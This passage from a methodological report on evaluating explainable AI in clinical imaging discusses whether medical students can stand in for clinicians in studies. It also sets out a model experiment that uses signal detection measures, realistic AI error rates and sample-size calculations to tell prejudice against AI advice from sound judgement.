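Another approach is to recruit people who can do the task, whatever their job title. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on 85 people, from medical students to radiology residents, mostly from the UK and Romania. In a screening form, 223 applicants rated their own ability to read chest X-rays and took a quiz on three films that a medical student should be able to interpret.

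The researchers excluded specialist radiologists because they wanted participants who knew enough not to depend completely on the AI but would still pay attention to it. They also argued that decision support is most useful to people with medical training who are not experts in the task, particularly where radiologists are scarce. Radiologists would have been less realistic participants for testing a tool meant for those users.

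Each person read 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four forms of help: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with a text explanation, or with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three experienced radiologists had judged whether each finding was correct and how much correct information each explanation contained.

Across all the X-rays, the form of help made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. Some of the study's effects were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

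The participants nevertheless liked text best and heat maps least. They estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were right equally often. If Kayser and colleagues had asked only about preferences, they would have recommended the form of explanation most likely to mislead people.

The screening seems to have produced a group of participants with fairly similar accuracy. Accuracy varied more between X-rays than between participants. If a typical participant reads a typical X-ray correctly 75% of the time, the variation that Kayser and colleagues estimated implies that about two thirds of participants would score between 70% and 79%, while about two thirds of the X-rays would have success rates between 64% and 84%.

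This is encouraging for researchers who want to combine students and doctors, but it doesn't prove that they can. Every X-ray came with AI advice, which would have pulled strong and weak readers towards the same answers. The statistical model also had no term for level of training. Students and doctors could have been equally accurate on average and still have reacted differently to the explanations.

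A quiz also measures only part of the difference between a student and a doctor. It can show whether someone recognises pneumonia on an X-ray, but not how they weigh a missed diagnosis against an unnecessary scan.

### Real users and real tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a way to decide how much these differences matter. They distinguish three ways to evaluate explanations:

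- Application-grounded evaluation tests the people who would use the system on the task they would use it for, such as doctors diagnosing patients.
- Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simpler task that keeps the essential part of the real one. Lay people can take part.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no participants and measures some property of the explanation, such as how few factors it mentions.

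A study still counts as application-grounded if experts do a shortened or partial version of the task. This helps in medicine, where few consultants will give up a whole day. A study can ask radiologists about a single finding per film, as Kayser and colleagues did with their participants, and still test real users.

Where students fit in this scheme depends on who will use the tool. If a hospital wants to give it to new doctors, final-year students are nearly the real users. If it is for GPs, the same students are closer to educated lay people, and the study is human-grounded. The study by Rago and colleagues is of the second kind, so its results are better evidence of how people read risk explanations than of how GPs will use QCancer.

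Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend simpler tests for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time, and do not treat these tests as inferior. But they consider it an open problem which features a simple test must share with the real task. Researchers who use students therefore have to check whether results from students predict results from clinicians, rather than rely on the resemblance between the two groups alone.

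They also recommend measuring how well explanations written by humans help other people do the task, a comparison that is rare in this field. If students do no better with a consultant's explanation than with the AI's, the problem may be what the students know rather than the AI's explanation.

Regulators are stricter about who takes part. Manufacturers use a final usability test to show that people can use a medical device safely. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration says that participants in this test should represent the device's intended users, and recommends at least 15 from each distinct user group. Two groups are distinct if they would do different tasks with the device, or if their characteristics would probably change how they use it.

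By this standard, a test on students would not be enough for software that consultants and GPs will use. The guidance is not binding, and it covers safe use, not whether explanations improve diagnosis. Fifteen people may be enough to discover that users misread a label, but too few to detect a modest change in accuracy.

### The case for students

The practical argument for students is that a study of 69 students may tell us more than a study of 16 clinicians. Suppose researchers want to know how clinicians would rate an explanation from 0 to 10, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what Rago and colleagues found. The standard errors are:

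16 clinicians: 2 ÷ √16 = 0.50

69 students: 2 ÷ √69 ≈ 0.24

The students' average is more precise, but it also misses the target by however much students differ from clinicians. On this reckoning, students give the better estimate only if that difference is smaller than:

√(0.50² − 0.24²) ≈ 0.44 points

Recruiting more students makes their average more precise but does not bring it closer to the clinicians' average. The difference between the two groups also varies with the question. In the German survey by Moldt and colleagues, students and clinicians did not differ in the practical benefits they expected, but the gap in identity threat was equivalent to more than a point on this scale.

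Students are more useful when researchers only want to know which of two explanations is better. They could rate everything a point too high and still put the explanations in the right order. Even the public and the medical students agreed on one such comparison, as both felt they understood Occlusion-1 text better than SHAP charts, by 0.8 and 0.7 points respectively.

Students may also have weaker prior opinions of medical AI. Of the students Rago and colleagues recruited, 59% had never heard of a cancer prediction algorithm and only 3% had used one. Their responses are therefore less likely to reflect dislike of an older product. But practising clinicians will bring that dislike to work, so a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists will use a new tool needs to hear from those who disliked the last one. Some students do have strong feelings about AI, as their answers about professional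 threat show.

The argument that students can stand in for clinicians because they are future users is much stronger for final-year students than for those early in their training. Final-year students will soon be junior doctors, and the tool may still be in use then. A second-year student will be a GP in perhaps ten years, and by then both the student and the software will have changed.

### The case against students

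In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, students deferred to the AI more than physicians did. A study of students may therefore exaggerate both the benefit of explanations when the AI is right and their harm when it is wrong. This is sometimes an advantage. A developer testing whether a fluent text explanation could mislead anyone will find out sooner from students. If it does mislead them, the developer has a reason to change it, even without knowing how many consultants it would mislead.

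The reverse inference is less safe. An explanation that does students no harm could still fail with experts, who may dismiss good advice because they learn nothing new from the explanation. Researchers could not detect this by studying only students.

A more serious objection is that students often can't check whether an explanation makes sense. A study of students may therefore measure how persuasive a heat map is rather than how well it helps users catch errors.

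Whether students can stand in for practising clinicians depends on what the explanation contains. Difficulty swallowing is a well-known warning sign of cancer of the gullet, so a medical student can tell that QCancer is right to give it weight. Most students, and probably most GPs, could not judge an explanation based on a subtle pattern in a rare skin lymphoma. The fair comparison is with the people who will use the tool, and a short test like the one Kayser and colleagues used can show whether the students have similar skill.

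Students also are not responsible for patients, and that responsibility could affect how carefully a doctor checks an AI's reasoning and how readily she follows it. But in an online experiment, the consultant's answers do not affect patients either. Researchers can give both groups a reason to try, as Kayser and colleagues did by doubling the payment for the best 20% of participants.

Financial incentives don't reproduce clinical responsibility very well. A prize for accuracy, for example, penalises a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equally, but doctors don't consider them equally bad. Experienced clinicians also have habits from years of responsibility for patients, such as looking for the most dangerous diagnosis first, which students are still learning. These habits may affect how clinicians read an explanation even when nothing is at stake.

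### Matching participants to the aim

Researchers could run most of a study on students and give some of the same cases to a smaller group of clinicians. If the clinicians respond to the explanations clearly differently, researchers should not apply the students' results to them. If the two groups respond similarly, the case for using students is stronger, although a comparison with so few clinicians would detect only large differences.

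The table sets out which participants suit each aim.

| Aim of the study | Suitable participants | Can students replace clinicians? |
|---|---|---|
| Readability: do users understand what the explanation says? | People with the users' knowledge of medical terms, charts and statistics, or patients if the explanation is for them | Usually, if the study tests actual comprehension and a few clinicians take the same test |
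| Trust: will users accept the tool and its explanations? | The clinicians who would use it, from a range of grades and specialties | Only for tools meant for students or new doctors |
| Error detection: do users notice when the AI is wrong? | People as skilled at the task as the users, with a test to confirm it | Only if their skill matches; harm to less skilled students is still a useful warning |
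| Clinical benefit: do patients get better care? | Qualified clinicians who make these decisions at work, ideally with real patients | No |

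## How can a study tell prejudice from sound judgement?

To detect prejudice, researchers must show similar people the same advice under different labels, and include enough wrong advice to find out whether caution was justified. The two chest X-ray experiments by Gaube and colleagues came closest to meeting both requirements, but the 2021 experiment had no explanations and the 2023 analysis covered only correct advice. In the wider literature on explanations, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated the vast majority of the studies it reviewed at moderate or high risk of bias.

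### A model study

Suppose researchers want to know whether experienced clinicians are prejudiced against an AI that looks for pneumothorax on chest X-rays. They recruit 252 final-year medical students and 252 clinicians with at least ten years of practice, and run the study like this:

1. Participants answer questions about their attitude to AI and their past use of it, then read 20 X-rays without help.
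2. Half of each group, chosen at random, read that the advice in the next part comes from an AI. The other half read that it comes from an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions give the same accuracy.
3. Half of the people under each label, again chosen at random, see an explanation with the advice.
4. Everyone reads 40 new X-rays. For each film, they give a first answer, see the advice and give a final answer. The advice is right on 32 films and wrong on 8, and the 8 differ from person to person.
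5. Participants rate the findings and their source in separate questions.

The explanation has to be believable whether the advice is labelled as coming from a person or a machine. Nobody would expect a radiologist to produce feature weights, but a mark on the film or a short written reason could come from either. Researchers also need to decide beforehand what the explanation is for, which is the first item in the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. Here its purpose is to help people decide when to accept advice. If it leads them to accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, it has only made the advice more persuasive.

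Participants may not believe that the two sources are equally accurate just because they are told so. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in an experiment with 272 participants. Showing how the AI had done on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. A practice round that shows the correct answers, identical under both labels, would therefore be more convincing than a sentence in the instructions. At the end, the researchers should ask participants who they thought had written the advice.

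Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| AI label and radiologist label | Whether the source changes how people treat the same advice |
| Right and wrong advice | How well people tell good advice from bad |
| With and without an explanation | Whether explanations improve that ability |
| Effect of the label on clinicians and on students | Whether experienced people react to AI differently |
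| Effect of the explanation on clinicians and on students | Whether results from students would apply to clinicians |

People prejudiced against AI would accept advice less often when it is labelled as coming from an AI, whether the advice is right or wrong. To attribute this prejudice to experience, researchers would also have to find that the label reduces acceptance more among clinicians than among students who read X-rays equally well.

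### Scoring reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as both judging the advice correctly and acting on that judgement. A single acceptance rate therefore can't measure it. Suppose clinician A accepts 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, while clinician B accepts 60% and 15%. Clinician A misses less correct advice than B but also follows more wrong advice.

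Signal detection theory converts each pair of percentages into two more useful measures, discrimination (d′) and the response criterion (c). It assumes that a clinician finds some advice more convincing than other advice, that correct advice is more convincing on average, and that she accepts any advice convincing enough to pass her threshold. Discrimination is the difference between how convincing she finds correct and wrong advice on average, in standard deviations. The criterion is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between those two averages, so it is positive when she is reluctant to accept advice and negative when she accepts it readily.

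d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice she accepts and F is the share of wrong advice she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.8) is 0.842 because 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above its centre.

Clinician A: d′ = 0.842 − (−0.253) ≈ 1.10 and c = −½ × (0.842 − 0.253) ≈ −0.29

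Clinician B: d′ = 0.253 − (−1.036) ≈ 1.29 and c = −½ × (0.253 − 1.036) ≈ 0.39

B is more reluctant than A to accept the AI's advice, but she is slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The table counts accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice as good decisions, so whether B makes better decisions than A depends on how accurate the AI is.

| Share of advice that is right | A's good decisions | B's good decisions |
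|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 73% |
| 80% | 76% | 65% |
| 95% | 79% | 61% |

B does better only if the AI is right less than about 56% of the time. With a more accurate AI, she loses more by being reluctant to take its advice than she gains by being better at telling good advice from bad. But we can't call her prejudiced against AI, because she may be just as reluctant to take advice from a colleague.

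A study can tell prejudice from sound judgement by using the label comparison. The next table uses invented percentages to show three ways a group of clinicians could react to the AI label.

| Reaction to the AI label | Correct and wrong advice accepted, radiologist label | Correct and wrong advice accepted, AI label | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | 80%, 40% | 63%, 23% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
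| Reluctance towards any adviser | 63%, 23% | 63%, 23% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Closer checking | 80%, 40% | 87%, 29% | +0.6 | 0.0 |

The prejudiced group demand more from the AI than from the radiologist and are no better at spotting its mistakes. Real results may fall between these patterns. Suppose clinicians accept 80% of correct advice under both labels, but accept 40% of wrong advice when it is labelled as the radiologist's and only 20% when it is labelled as the AI's. Both d′ and c are then higher for the AI. These clinicians are more reluctant to accept the AI's advice, but the only extra advice they reject is wrong, so it would be unfair to call them prejudiced.

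These scores are too imprecise for judging individuals. With 32 correct and 8 wrong pieces of advice for each person, the 0.2 difference between A's and B's discrimination has a standard error of about 0.8. The formula also fails when someone accepts none of the wrong advice, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) deals with this by adding 0.5 to every count. It also uses a statistical model that allows for the greater uncertainty when people see little wrong advice.

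Published values of d′ also need careful interpretation, because researchers apply the same formulas to different things. In *The message matters* (2024), an experiment on computer-aided searches for cancer, a false alarm is a report of a cancer that isn't there. A high d′ there means that someone is good at finding cancers, which they could be without using the computer's advice well.

### Recording first answers

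A clinician who ignores the advice and reads 75% of the films correctly would, in a yes-or-no task, match 75% of the correct advice and 25% of the wrong advice. Her d′ would be 1.35 and her c would be 0, so she would appear to use advice better than either A or B. A study could tell that the advice never changed her mind only if it had recorded her first answers.

Agreement can mislead in real data too. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) compared people who saw the AI's advice alongside the faces with people who saw it after making a first decision. When the AI was right, people who saw the advice immediately agreed with it more. But in the other group, 89% of first decisions had already matched the AI's correct answer. Once the researchers accounted for these matches, the people who decided first agreed with the AI more.

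In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the two differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In those cases, otology professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. When the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for the junior residents. The professors' rejections were better judged than the junior residents', although most were still mistakes. But the study had no comparison in which the advice was labelled as coming from a human.

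The ear study also shows why a study should show clinicians some films twice without AI advice. Clinicians abandoned 46 correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer, but in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with them. As in the endoscopy trial by Roser and colleagues, a second look alone may explain some of these changes.

People are often reluctant to adopt an AI's answer when it contradicts their own, so reluctance alone is a poor sign of prejudice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, and four of the datasets were medical. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ (ability to tell right advice from wrong) of 0.43 and a c (reluctance to adopt advice) of 0.63. Berger and colleagues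 likewise concluded that people use too little AI advice and are poor at telling which advice to use. Experienced clinicians with a c of 0.6 for AI advice would therefore be about as reluctant as the people in these datasets.

Asking clinicians for an answer before they see the AI's advice could make them less willing to change their minds. The researchers could check this by showing the advice immediately to a small, randomly chosen group and comparing the accuracy of that group's final answers with everyone else's.

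### Measuring skill and attitudes beforehand

The 20 X-rays that participants read without AI measure their skill at the task, which the researchers should record separately from years of practice. Berger and colleagues found that people's accuracy without AI strongly predicted their accuracy with it, so a fair comparison matches students and clinicians with similar unaided scores. Those scores should come from different X-rays than the ones read with AI advice, to avoid the regression to the mean that Yu and colleagues found.

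This comparison works only if the groups overlap in skill. If every clinician reads X-rays better than every student, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of years of practice from the effect of skill. The researchers could recruit long-serving GPs who rarely read X-rays, and add a group of radiology residents who read them every day but qualified recently. The GPs should show the larger label gap if years of practice cause prejudice, and the residents should show it if training in the task does.

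Researchers also need to measure participants' attitudes before showing them the advice, because a few bad suggestions could lower a participant's opinion of AI in general. *The Impact of Healthcare Professionals’ Characteristics* (2026) found that professionals who were more open to new technology rated a decision-support tool as more useful, and that a group with less experience of such tools was more satisfied with it. Asking about openness and experience beforehand would also help reveal the selection effects that can distort surveys.

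Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 11 measured attitudes beforehand, but none tested whether those attitudes affected performance. The model study could test this. If prejudice explains the label gap, the gap should be widest among people who already had a low opinion of AI, and those people should make worse decisions under the AI label as a result. Researchers should report the gap between students and clinicians both with and without adjustment for attitude, because adjusting would hide any effect of experience that works through attitude.

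A trust questionnaire can't replace a record of what people did. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) is a validation study in which 146 people had made a different triage decision from the AI's and could move towards its advice. Their trust scores correlated at 0.35 with how far they relied on the advice, accounting for about 12% of the variation in their reliance. Scores on an older, more general trust survey had a weaker correlation of 0.24. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, found that people trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

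### Realistic error rates

A study with too much wrong advice can make sensible people look prejudiced, or the reverse. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey of 33 people, half of the AI diagnoses were wrong. Clinician B's reluctance would have served her slightly better there than A's readiness, but it would serve her much worse with a tool that is right 95% of the time. Participants may also notice that the advice is poor and become more cautious as the study goes on.

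However, an AI with a realistic accuracy of 95% makes only two mistakes in 40 films, which is far too few to measure how one person responds to them. Getting eight mistakes would take 160 films, and few consultants have time for that, so the model study uses an 80% rate as a compromise. Giving different people wrong advice on different films also helps, because the results then depend less on whether a particular film is unusually confusing. The researchers could test a second group at 95% to see whether people adjust their threshold to the tool's accuracy.

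### How many people are enough?

The number of participants depends on the question. Suppose researchers want to know whether an explanation improves students' scores by half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. They want an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. These choices give the 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

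An exact calculation gives 64, so the study needs 128 students, half with explanations and half without.

Finding out whether the explanation helps students more than clinicians is much harder. The researchers must now estimate two effects, one in each group, and subtract one from the other. Both estimates contain random error, so the variance of the difference is twice as large:

people per cell = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 126

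The study has four groups (students and clinicians, with and without explanations), so the total is 504 participants. This is enough only if the explanation's effects on students and clinicians differ by at least half a standard deviation. If the explanation improves students' scores by half a standard deviation and clinicians' by a quarter, the effects differ by only a quarter, and the study needs about 2,000 participants. The median study in the review by Jackson and colleagues had 86.

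In the model study, the researchers assign labels and explanations independently, so they can use all 504 people both to compare how the label affects students and clinicians and to compare how the explanation affects them.

They could reduce the number of participants much further by showing each person half of the films with explanations and half without. If people's scores with and without explanations have a correlation of 0.5, about 64 students and 64 clinicians would be enough to compare how explanations affect the two groups. But each person would then see only four pieces of wrong advice with an explanation and four without, and may keep looking for the features that earlier explanations pointed out. Each person should still see only one label, as in the 2021 X-ray experiment.

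In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, a small sample was enough to show a clear preference. All 33 people rated eight kinds of explanation and an AI diagnosis with no explanation, so each person's ratings could be compared with each other. For use in practice, a box around the problem area with a written report scored 3.88 out of 5, while a heat map with a report scored 2.88. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 5.01). The result would be useful to a developer who wants to know which of the two displays this group prefers.

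The sample is much too small to show whether experience matters. The paper describes the participants as 33 physicians, but its percentages imply about 16 assistant physicians, 8 specialists, 4 senior physicians and 5 medical students. Comparing 4 senior physicians with 5 students would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were more than two standard deviations. In the larger surveys, the differences between career stages were all below one standard deviation.

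Even the finding that half of the participants trusted false diagnoses is imprecise, because with 33 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. The survey also did not record participants' diagnoses before they saw the AI's answer, so some may have made the same mistakes on their own. Participants made the most false diagnoses when shown heat maps, but each kind of explanation came with only one wrong AI diagnosis, so a difficult X-ray could also explain that result.

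### Repeating the study over time

Clinicians who have just started using a tool know little about its faults, so an hour-long experiment measures a first impression. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 hospital studies by how long the software had been in use. Worries about the accuracy of the data behind the recommendations rarely appeared until 7 to 12 months after the software was introduced. In one study of chemotherapy prescribing, clinicians became more "watchful" of automated behaviour as they used the system more. In studies two to five years after introduction, clinicians often weighed recommendations against their own judgement and rejected those that didn't fit.

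This looks like people learning when to trust a tool, but the evidence is indirect. Newton and colleagues mostly compared different systems in different hospitals, and none of the studies was designed to track changes over time. They excluded another 196 papers because they did not report how long after the software's introduction the data were collected. Only 13 of the 67 studies were purely about AI or machine learning, while 45 were about software based on rules or guidelines. The review also reports that junior doctors typically had more favourable views than senior doctors, but cites only one study for this, about an antibiotic advice system.

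Researchers could repeat the model study with the same people after they have used the AI at work for three months and again after a year, with new films each time. If clinicians learn the tool's weaknesses, their discrimination should improve under the AI label. If the tool is good and their early reluctance was reasonable caution, the label gap should shrink as they see its results. If the gap stays the same after a year of good advice and discrimination doesn't improve, that would be much stronger evidence of prejudice than the results of any single session. The researchers would need to record software updates, because clinicians may be right to doubt a tool again after it changes.

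Each round should also include people who have just started using the tool. None of the studies that Newton and colleagues reviewed examined how new users start using a system already in place, although junior doctors who rotate between hospitals do this several times a year.
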